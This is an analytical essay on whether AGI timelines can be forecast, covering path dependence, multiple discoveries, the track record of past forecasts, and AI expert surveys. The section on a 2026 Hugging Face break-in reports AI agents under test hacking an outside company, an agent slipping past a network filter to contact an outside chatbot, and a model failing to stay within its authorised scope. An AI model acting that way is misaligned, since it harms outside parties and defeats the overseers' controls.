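| 1 | A | A | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | B | B | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | A | A | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | A | A | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | B | B | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | A | A | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | A | A | 5 | 2 |
| 8 | B | **A** | 6 | 2 |

Customer 8 prefers B but buys A, because A is now worth 12.5 to her and B is worth 12. From then on everybody buys A. If customers 3 and 4 had preferred B instead, B would have won the whole market after customer 5.

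When A is k sales ahead, its chance of winning is (3 + k)/6, so if the first customer buys A, its chance rises from 50% to 67%. The size of this effect depends on how strong the increasing returns are. If each sale adds only 0.1 to a technology's value, a technology needs a lead of 26 to win, and the first sale raises A's chance only from 50% to 52%. If sales add nothing, everyone buys their own favourite and the market splits about evenly, which is easy to forecast.

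Arthur also argued that the worse technology can win. In another of his examples, A is worth 10 to its first user and B is worth 4, but B's value grows three times as fast with each adoption. Everyone chooses A, although B would have been worth more after thirty adoptions.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History* (1995) that people try to prevent this. If B is going to be better, its owner can expect future profits and can afford to sell it cheaply at first. In the table, a discount of slightly more than 0.5 would have won customer 8 back. They distinguished cases where an early choice merely has lasting effects, where people regret it only with hindsight, and where people could have known better at the time but still ended up with the worse option. They accepted that the first two are common but doubted that anybody had found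 a convincing example of the third.

The best-known example that Liebowitz and Margolis disputed was the QWERTY keyboard, which the economist Paul David had presented in 1985 as an inferior design that survived through historical accident. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they traced much of the evidence for the rival Dvorak layout to a wartime US Navy trial in which August Dvorak seems to have been involved. A government test in 1956 found no good reason to retrain typists on Dvorak.

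This reply is stronger against Arthur's claim about inefficiency than against his claim about unpredictability. If two technologies are equally good, nobody has much reason to pay for a discount, and chance can still determine which one wins. Arthur's model may well fit the choice of AI chips or network designs, where each user adds software and know-how that later users can draw on. That would make the path hard to predict. It would affect AGI's date only if researchers had settled on a method that can't produce AGI, or would take much longer to do so, and nobody with enough money was backing an alternative.

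### Inventions made twice

People have often made the same invention independently, which suggests that inventions don't depend heavily on particular people. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 cases. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at the theory of natural selection. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for the telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that once the necessary knowledge and tools exist, somebody will probably make the invention.

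In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton reported that he and Elinor Barber had examined 264 discoveries made independently by more than one person. Of these, 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. He argued that many discoveries appear to have had one discoverer only because other researchers dropped the work when they saw the result in print.

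These counts are weaker evidence of inevitability than they seem. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argued in 1979 that they look much as they would if discovery were largely luck. Suppose many researchers each have a small, independent chance of making a discovery. The number who succeed then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the ratio of threefold to twofold discoveries is one third of the average number of discoverers. Merton's figures give an average of 3 × 51/179, or about 0.85. With that average, 43% of the discoveries within reach go unmade in the period, 36% have one discoverer and only 21% have two or more. (The fit is rough. It implies about 11 discoveries with four discoverers, and Merton counted 17.)

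Important ideas can still often have to wait, even if many discoveries have been made independently by several people. The risk of a wait depends on how many people are looking. If the average number of people who make a given discovery rises from 0.85 to 5, the chance that everyone misses it falls from 43% to under 1%. AI has an enormous number of researchers working on similar problems, which favours the view that no single person has much effect on when a discovery is made. The argument is weaker if the missing idea is one that hardly anybody is looking for.

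A recent case in AI comes close to a multiple discovery. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, first appeared in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which o1-mini scored 136.6. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that scored 139.7, and Google had one that scored 136.2. Anthropic followed in February with a model that scored 141.8.

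These companies could see that OpenAI's approach worked, so they may not have found it independently. But their speed suggests that if OpenAI had collapsed in 2023, someone else would have built reasoning models before long.

Even a moderate delay would have mattered. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since those first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. If reasoning models caused the whole difference, getting them a year later would have left the index about 8 points lower, or roughly seven months behind at today's pace. But they may not have caused all of it, because an earlier Epoch AI analysis put the acceleration in April 2024, before any of these models came out.

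### The break-in at Hugging Face

The summer of 2026 provides a more direct test. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

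On 20 September another OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI responded by pausing all other tool-use training of its most capable models. Eight days later Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The model had been due for public release in October.

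If accidents easily change how fast AI improves, these should have changed it. Epoch AI made its projection from data available on 1 September, so the projection can be tested against later models.

| Release in 2026 | Model | Index score | Epoch AI's trend for that date (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 160.1 (157.2–164.8) |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 162.0 (158.9–166.9) |
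| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 165.3 (162.0–170.8) |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Level with Claude Fable 5.2 at the top | About 168.2 (164.7–174.3) |

Jaeho Lee reports the score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. It is close to the trend, but OpenAI was already using GPT-6 Astra internally in early August, before most of the pauses could have affected it. Models from November are better evidence. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that these two models lead Epoch AI's index, and thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes them as level with each other. Their lead means that the record rose after the pauses, but it could still have fallen below the trend.

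Even an exact score would probably not have revealed the effect. The trend rises by about 1.2 points a month, and the lower end of the range for mid-November is 3.5 points below it, so a new record-setting model would have to be about three months late to fall outside the range. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. That delay of two and a half to seven weeks corresponds to less than 2 points on the index.

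The wait was not unusual either. GPT-6.2 Astra came 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, and earlier in the year GPT-5.6 Sol came 77 days after GPT-5.5 Pro. GPT-4, released in March 2023, stayed at the top of the index for almost a year, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls a record. Progress at the frontier is uneven enough that a pause of a few weeks would not stand out.

The index also tracks the best model from any company, and OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. Google released Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 then overtook them on many tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that the lead also passed from Google to Anthropic on a separate index from the firm Artificial Analysis. The pauses may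 have helped OpenAI's rivals, but this is hard to tell because the lead had often changed before the pauses.

The incidents had clearer effects on politics. In September, Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in. The Federal Trade Commission's wider investigation of AI companies is harder to attribute to the break-in, because Axios reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. If such inquiries lead to new rules, an accident in one company's tests will have influenced AGI's effects, and perhaps its date, in ways that no index of test scores can measure.

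The index is an imperfect measure of progress towards AGI. Hong gave six models, including the two leaders, real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. In thezvi's view, GPT-6.2 Astra is highly intelligent but poor at working out what its user wants, and most reactions he collected were negative.

The events of 2026 therefore count against only the strongest form of the sceptics' claim, in which one dramatic accident visibly changes the pace of progress within months. Training that OpenAI postponed in August could still affect models released well into 2027. A single model below Epoch AI's trend line would be little evidence of a slowdown, but five in a row would happen by chance only about 3% of the time if each new model were equally likely to land above or below the line.

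## How past long-term forecasts turned out

The most direct way to find out whether long-term forecasts work is to check old ones. Luke Muehlhauser tried this for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that wanted to know how much to rely on forecasts ten or more years ahead. He reports in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that he learned little of value.

He first looked for studies that had graded large collections of old forecasts, and found a few, all with serious flaws. He then collected old forecasts to grade himself, but decided the results probably wouldn't be worth the effort. Finally, he commissioned a new study from researchers who had graded technology forecasts before, but that study also had problems.

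### Why old forecasts are hard to grade

Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. One from 1964 was that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count, or one that beat people at chess. Other forecasts were clear enough to grade. One from 1972 was for 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere by 2000 (the actual figure was about 370), and one from 1980 was for a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000 (it was about 6.1 billion).

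Forecasters also rarely said how sure they were, so nobody can check their calibration. Hardly any exercise included a baseline, such as a poll of educated people or a straight line through past data, so graders can't tell skilled forecasters from those who picked easy questions. Forecasters had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent exercises ever went back to check the results.

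Graders make mistakes too. One study treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that three deep-space ground stations would have in 1985. The graders marked it as thirteen years off because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. Another forecast, from 1978, was that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which is fairly close, but the graders marked the forecast wrong because the figure had already reached 55% in 1985. We therefore can't conclude much from a statistic like "40% of old forecasts came true" unless we know how the graders judged them.

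### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by writing precise questions in advance and asking for probabilities. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). His 284 experts made about 29,000 predictions, according to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014). Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that for a typical question they rated three possible outcomes from 0 to 10. For example, they might divide ten points among economic growth below 1.75%, growth from 1.75% to 3.25%, and growth above 3.25%.

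Tetlock measured calibration and discrimination, the latter being how well a forecaster separates events that happen from those that don't. Muehlhauser reproduces the scores and Tetlock's guide to reading them, which can be used to convert the scores into percentages. The "non-experts" in the table were experts on other subjects.

| Forecasts | Typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency | Share of the variation in outcomes predicted |
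|---|---|---|
| Experts, 1–2 years ahead | 15% | 16% |
| Experts, mostly 3–5 years ahead | 16% | 13% |
| Non-experts, 1–2 years ahead | 15% | 14% |
| Non-experts, mostly 3–5 years ahead | 14% | 13% |

Accuracy fell only slightly as forecasts looked further ahead. Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote in *Superforecasting* (2015) that accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", and people often cite this as proof that long-term forecasts are hopeless. Muehlhauser had assumed from that claim that the drop was larger. The 2005 book also contains almost nothing about forecasts ten years ahead, because the ten years had passed for only a few of them.

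The experts Tetlock studied were not very accurate even at short range. A review of *Superforecasting* reports that about 15% of the events they gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of the events they considered certain did not. Collins notes in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that they were less accurate than a simple rule that the recent past will continue. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who applied one big theory to everything, which is a reason to be wary of AGI forecasts that rest on a single theory. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Collins also mentions, thinks Tetlock was too hard on the experts because he left out the easy questions, on which they would have comfortably beaten random guesses.

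### Twenty-five years ahead

Tetlock also collected some much longer-range forecasts. In 1988 he asked 13 forecasters, and in 1997 another 34, how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 panel also estimated the chance that particular borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. The last forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored them in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. They had chosen things that change slowly to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

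| 25-year forecasts | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the change happened | 12% | 23% |
| Brier score, specialists in the subject | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Brier score, other forecasters | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Brier score from always giving the base rate | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The base rate in the last row is the true frequency over the twenty-five years. Nobody could have known it in advance, so it is harder to beat than it may seem. The nuclear specialists beat it easily. On average, they gave a 72% chance to the cases in which a country declared itself a nuclear power and 9% to the cases in which it didn't. The corresponding averages for specialists in border disputes were 37% and 14%, and they were no more accurate than the other forecasters.

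On the R² scale from the Fragile Families Challenge, the nuclear specialists scored about 0.5 at twenty-five years, and the border forecasters scored a little over 0.1. The border forecasters were close to their prediction horizon, while the nuclear specialists were still well short of theirs. These results count against the view that small events make every long-term forecast about human affairs worthless, and equally against the view that expertise can be relied on to help.

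The nuclear result depends on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, so a handful of specialists who followed those three countries closely could account for most of the advantage. Tetlock and colleagues also acknowledge that the panels were small, that the forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and that the scale offered nothing between 0 and 10%, so 65% of all answers were zero. A sceptic can say that the specialists were lucky or that the questions were easy. Tetlock and colleagues reply that the specialists kept their advantage on the hard cases alone, but they agree that one set of questions from a fairly calm period can't settle the matter. They think both camps can explain away almost any result, and that each should state beforehand what would change its mind.

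They also found that accuracy scores can mislead when the event is a rare disaster. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the other forecasters gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If somebody had, the specialists' Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. An expert who thinks a catastrophe less likely than most people do will have the better record until it happens. The same applies to an AI researcher who has said for twenty years that AGI is not close.

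### Lists of future inventions

Technology forecasts are closer to the subject of AGI, but few include probabilities. The best-known list is in *The Year 2000* (1967). Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, named 100 innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade the list. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, the panel judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. Kahn and Wiener correctly predicted that businesses would use computers everywhere and that satellites would broadcast directly to homes, but they were wrong about human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

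Whether 45% is good depends on how sure they were. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. They also gave a second list of "less likely" innovations at odds that went as high as 83%, from which Muehlhauser infers that they put everything on the main list above that. If they gave each item 90%, their Brier score was

0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45

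That is far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. Muehlhauser isn't certain of his reading, because elsewhere in the book Kahn and Wiener deny that they are trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. Also, no one in 1967 asked other experts about the same 100 items, so nobody knows how hard they were to predict.

The accuracy of the forecasts varied a lot by field. Albright's panel judged about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication correct, and fewer than half in the other fields. The economist John Kay (1998) describes a similar split in *The future is not what it used to be*. He argues that someone in 1966 who projected the historical pace of progress in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened. That person would have expected too little only in electronics.

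This is mildly encouraging for people who forecast AI from trends in computing power. But unlike AGI, satellite broadcasting and office computers were extensions of things engineers could already build in 1967.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Specialists in the technology did no better than anyone else. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. If the same holds for AI, forecasts of what AGI will do to wages or politics deserve less trust than forecasts of when it will arrive, even though they are often stated more confidently.

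Wise's and Albright's figures could mislead if the forecasts that historians find are unusual. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wanted to assess forecasters who had thought seriously about something like AI but weren't famous for having been right. As he explains in *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022), he asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade the predictions of three leading mid-twentieth-century science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Asimov and Clarke got nearly half of their gradable predictions right, and Heinlein about a third.

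Karnofsky considers this a respectable record, since many of the predictions were specific and far from obvious. It is a reasonable answer to people who say that long-range predictions always look ridiculous later, but it falls well short of showing that the writers were skilled, because nobody knows what share an ordinary educated person would have got right. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, took his forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, again to avoid choosing them by their success, and judged them much more harshly. Part of the difference comes from grading, since a lenient grader can count a vague prediction as correct when a strict one would count it as wrong.

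### Seventy years of predicting AI

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took thirty-nine. Simon wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, which would have meant AGI by 1985. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years, though Minsky said the magazine had misquoted him.

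These men knew as much about AI as anyone at the time. They had watched programs prove theorems and play passable draughts after only a few years of work, and they assumed progress would continue at a similar pace. They also gave no probabilities, so we can't tell whether Simon was nearly certain of his forecast for 1985 or thought it just more likely than not.

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala used 257 predictions about AI, dating from 1950 onwards, that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had collected. Of these, 95 gave a time for the arrival of human-level AI. Some predictors gave a range or a vague phrase, so Armstrong and Sotala reduced each prediction to a single year. They also sorted the predictors into experts and non-experts.

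More than a third of the 95 predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. This pattern is the source of the joke that AGI is always twenty years away. The usual explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to be exciting and late enough that nobody will hold the forecaster to it. Armstrong and Sotala found no clear difference between predictions by experts and non-experts, or between predictions that had already failed and those whose date was still to come.

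The joke overstates the finding, since only a little over a third of the predictions fell in that range. The collection also includes only statements that people chose to publish, and someone who expects AGI in 2150 has little reason to write an article about it. AI Impacts later reanalyzed the same data and found that people working on AGI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did. Putting everyone into two groups had hidden this difference. AI Impacts also found that statements from before 1980 were more optimistic than later ones.

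A date that keeps receding isn't necessarily a mistake, either. Suppose that AGI depends on a discovery that has a 3.4% chance of happening each year, whatever has happened before. The chance that it happens within twenty years is

1 − (1 − 0.034)²⁰ ≈ 50%

An honest forecaster in 1960 would therefore give even odds of the discovery within twenty years, and if it still hadn't happened, she would say the same in 1980 and 2000. Anyone who remembered only the dates would think her foolish. But this defence works only for forecasters who gave even odds, and Simon sounded more certain than that. After several decades without the discovery, she should also start to wonder whether 3.4% a year was too high.

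### Impossible, or badly done?

The forecasts in this section show two faults. One is overconfidence, as with Kahn and Wiener. Forecasters can correct it, at least in principle, by stating lower probabilities, and most of these forecasters had no training in doing so and never saw their scores. The other fault is being unable to tell which events will happen. Lower probabilities don't help with that, and it may be impossible to correct if the events depend on accidents. Tetlock's border specialists, for example, gave probabilities that matched the actual frequencies fairly well, but they were not much better than the base rate at identifying which borders would move.

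The poor record of technology forecasts is mostly evidence of the first fault. Hardly anyone before Tetlock had measured how well careful forecasters could do over long periods, so the record doesn't show that better forecasters must also fail. Simon might still have been wrong with better methods, because nobody in 1965 had a way to work out how many ideas were still missing.

Every prediction that AGI would arrive by a date now past has failed, unless one counts today's systems as AGI. Until AGI arrives, the only predicted arrival dates that can be checked are those that were too early. If AGI arrives in 2040, a list of the predictions that had come due by 2026 would contain only failures, even if half of all forecasters since 1950 had named 2040. The list shows that many people were too optimistic, but not how many were right or too pessimistic. Predictions that AGI would *not* arrive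 by some date have all been correct so far for the same reason, and the people who made them deserve no more credit.

People also remember forecasts selectively. Many articles quote Simon's sentence because it was bold, wrong and written by a future Nobel laureate. Far fewer people remember Donald Michie's survey from the early 1970s, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues list among the early attempts to forecast advanced AI. The median estimate among the computer scientists Michie surveyed was that human-level machine intelligence would take about fifty years, or until the early 2020s. That may prove too early, but it was much later than Simon's date or the one that *Life* attributed to Minsky.

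Believers in forecasting, by contrast, select the successes. Russell and Norvig's chess extrapolation is famous because it gave the right year, 1997. If two hundred people had each picked a year at random between 1996 and 2015, about ten would have picked 1997, and their methods might now be cited as evidence that forecasting works. Muehlhauser observes that nearly all arguments about long-range forecasting rely on selected examples like this. Supporters list a few predictions that look prescient, opponents list a few that failed badly, and neither side reports how many forecasts of each kind people made.

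The nuclear forecasts are the best evidence that anyone has predicted events twenty-five years ahead through skill, so it matters how closely forecasting AGI resembles forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that the specialists did well because the engineering needed for a bomb is well understood, unlike the politics that move borders. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006. But by 1997 the bomb was half a century old, and everyone knew that it worked and roughly what a country needed to build one. Forecasting AGI is more like trying in 1930, before anyone had discovered fission, to predict when the first atomic bomb would be built. The specialists' success would be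 a better guide to how soon other companies would build AGI after the first had done so.

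## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments, checked against results

Most old forecasts of AI gave no probabilities and had no comparison group. In more recent surveys and tournaments, hundreds of people have answered the same questions, usually with probabilities, and some of their answers can now be checked against results.

### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, inviting people who had recently published at leading AI conferences and journals. Portfolio reports that, for the latest round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies (about 10%). It analysed 1,580 of these after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake. The organisers think the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues.

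A low response rate can bias a survey if people who expect AGI soon are more likely to reply. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, looked for this kind of bias in the 2023 round and found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. That is mildly reassuring, but nobody knows what those who didn't reply think about AGI.

| Round | Answers | 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 50% chance that every occupation can be automated | Gap |
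|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In 2016 the forecast date for AI to be able to do every task was 2061. (Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 round, but Grace and her co-authors say the 2047 date is 13 years earlier than the 2022 one, which implies 2060.) The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in a little over eight years, and most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

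The gap between the answers to the two questions has nearly halved since 2022, but at least one column must still be badly wrong, and the survey doesn't show which. Sarma and colleagues add that different ways of asking about the *same* milestone can move the answer by ten to fifteen years, as much as the whole change between 2022 and 2023. That change is still informative because AI Impacts used very similar questions each time, but I would trust it more than any single date in the table if AI Impacts hadn't also widened its choice of conferences at the same time.

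The dates also depend on calculations that readers seldom see. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement. Suppose three researchers put the chance of AGI by 2042 at 95%, 40% and 30%. The average is 55%, so the group's even-odds date comes before 2042, but the median of the same answers is 40%, which puts the date after 2042.

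### An unsolved problem in mathematics

The December 2024 survey included a question about when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. According to Todd, the researchers' median answer was about 2054.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations that describe moving fluids. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) writes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that the work reportedly took up to 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing. No one has independently verified the claim, and Todd notes that formal validation could take several years.

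An earlier result has stronger support. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a general-purpose model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) stresses that the claim had support beyond the company's word. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, wrote in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that he would have recommended the paper to a top journal "without any hesitation". He expects more such results soon, though he allows that AI may not yet be able to find proofs that need a long series of separate ideas.

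The researchers' forecast may already have failed, depending on whether the Erdős problem counts under the phrase "such as". The problem had been open for eighty years, but it is less famous than a Millennium problem. If it counts, the event came about 28 years before the median date.

The miss is smaller than it sounds, because a median date isn't a prediction that nothing will happen before it. A researcher who thought the chance was the same every year, with a cumulative chance of 50% by 2054, would have given about 4% to the event happening by September 2026, and things with a 4% chance do happen. The miss is more telling because other forecasters made it too. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, asked in 2025 whether AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help with one, gave a 10% chance by 2027. Todd's own figure for the end of 2027 was 7%,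 which he calls "woefully off". He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics, but a single success may stand out only because people forget the bold predictions that failed.

*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports on 49 unsolved problems attached to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI uses to test AI models. By the autumn of 2026, AI had solved five on its own and five more together with people. The joint solutions included one of the three problems classed as breakthroughs and one of the six classed as major advances. Very few of the researchers surveyed in 2024 probably expected this within two years, but most of the problems remain unsolved.

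### The Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and similar subjects. Over four months the participants made forecasts, first alone and then in teams, and tried to change one another's minds with written arguments. The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy on the most distant questions, so on those they rewarded people for predicting what other skilled forecasters would answer.

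The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the outcomes of the 38 questions, out of 172, that had been resolved by mid-2025. Four of those 38 concerned AI test results. The tests included MATH (competition maths problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

| What happened | Probability from experts in the subject | Probability from superforecasters |
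|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups thought all four outcomes unlikely, the superforecasters much more so. The outcomes weren't independent, because all four depended on how fast language models improved. If they count as a single piece of evidence, they were about 3 times as likely on the experts' view as on the superforecasters'. Multiplying the probabilities in each column, which would be right if the outcomes were independent, raises that factor to about 65. So the results favour the experts' view of AI, by a factor somewhere between 3 and 65.

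Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate, partly because the experts did worse on climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so their smaller errors on AI may partly reflect a general optimism about new technology.

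Neither group, taken as individuals, did better than two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

The tournament's forecasts for advanced AI depended on the wording of the question as much as those in the AI Impacts survey did. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar 2023) reports median dates of 2060 from superforecasters and 2046 from experts for a single system that can pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and learn an old Atari game quickly. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters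 gave only a 13% chance that cheap AI able to fully replace human labour, or a change of similar size, would come by 2070.

Those two answers could both be right, since the second standard is much harder to meet. Another pair of answers was inconsistent. The superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, and a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the second figure should be at least as high as the first. The difference is small, but the superforecasters were chosen for their skill with probabilities, and the error suggests that they had no settled view behind such numbers.

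### A monthly panel and Todd's scorecard

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also surveyed a standing panel every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations, and the institute also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. The median expert expected that by 2030, AI would use 7% of American electricity, assist in 18% of working hours and provide daily companionship to 15% of adults. The institute collects these forecasts so that people can check them against results.

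The panel also had problems with the wording of a question that described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that even the "slow" scenario came close to AGI, so sceptics had no suitable option. The institute had also asked what share of panellists would later say that each scenario best matched reality, but at first reported the answers as ordinary probabilities. It corrected the text after criticism, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. The average expert expected 23% of panellists to pick the rapid scenario, but someone certain that progress will be moderate could give the same answer if they expected some of the panel to disagree.

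Todd sat on this panel. In October 2026 he compared his own forecasts, and those of superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and the public, with what had happened over the previous eighteen months. He concluded that almost everyone had underestimated the pace of progress, superforecasters and the public most of all. Company leaders were the main exception, being slightly too optimistic. He found that what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen months.

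| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Panel's median expert: 55% by 2027, 75% by 2030. Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (hard programming problems) | Panel's median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030. Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 33% or 53% around the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task, in human time, that AI completes with 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
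| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The panel's FrontierMath figures come from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). They support Todd's account, since AI passed the level the median expert expected for 2030 about four years early. However, the safety report describes the panel's question as covering undergraduate-level problems, whereas Todd refers only to FrontierMath, which also has a much harder tier. Epoch AI also published a corrected version of the benchmark in June 2026, which addressed errors in 42% of all problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Some of the rise to 94% may therefore reflect these corrections, though they can hardly explain a jump of 54 points.

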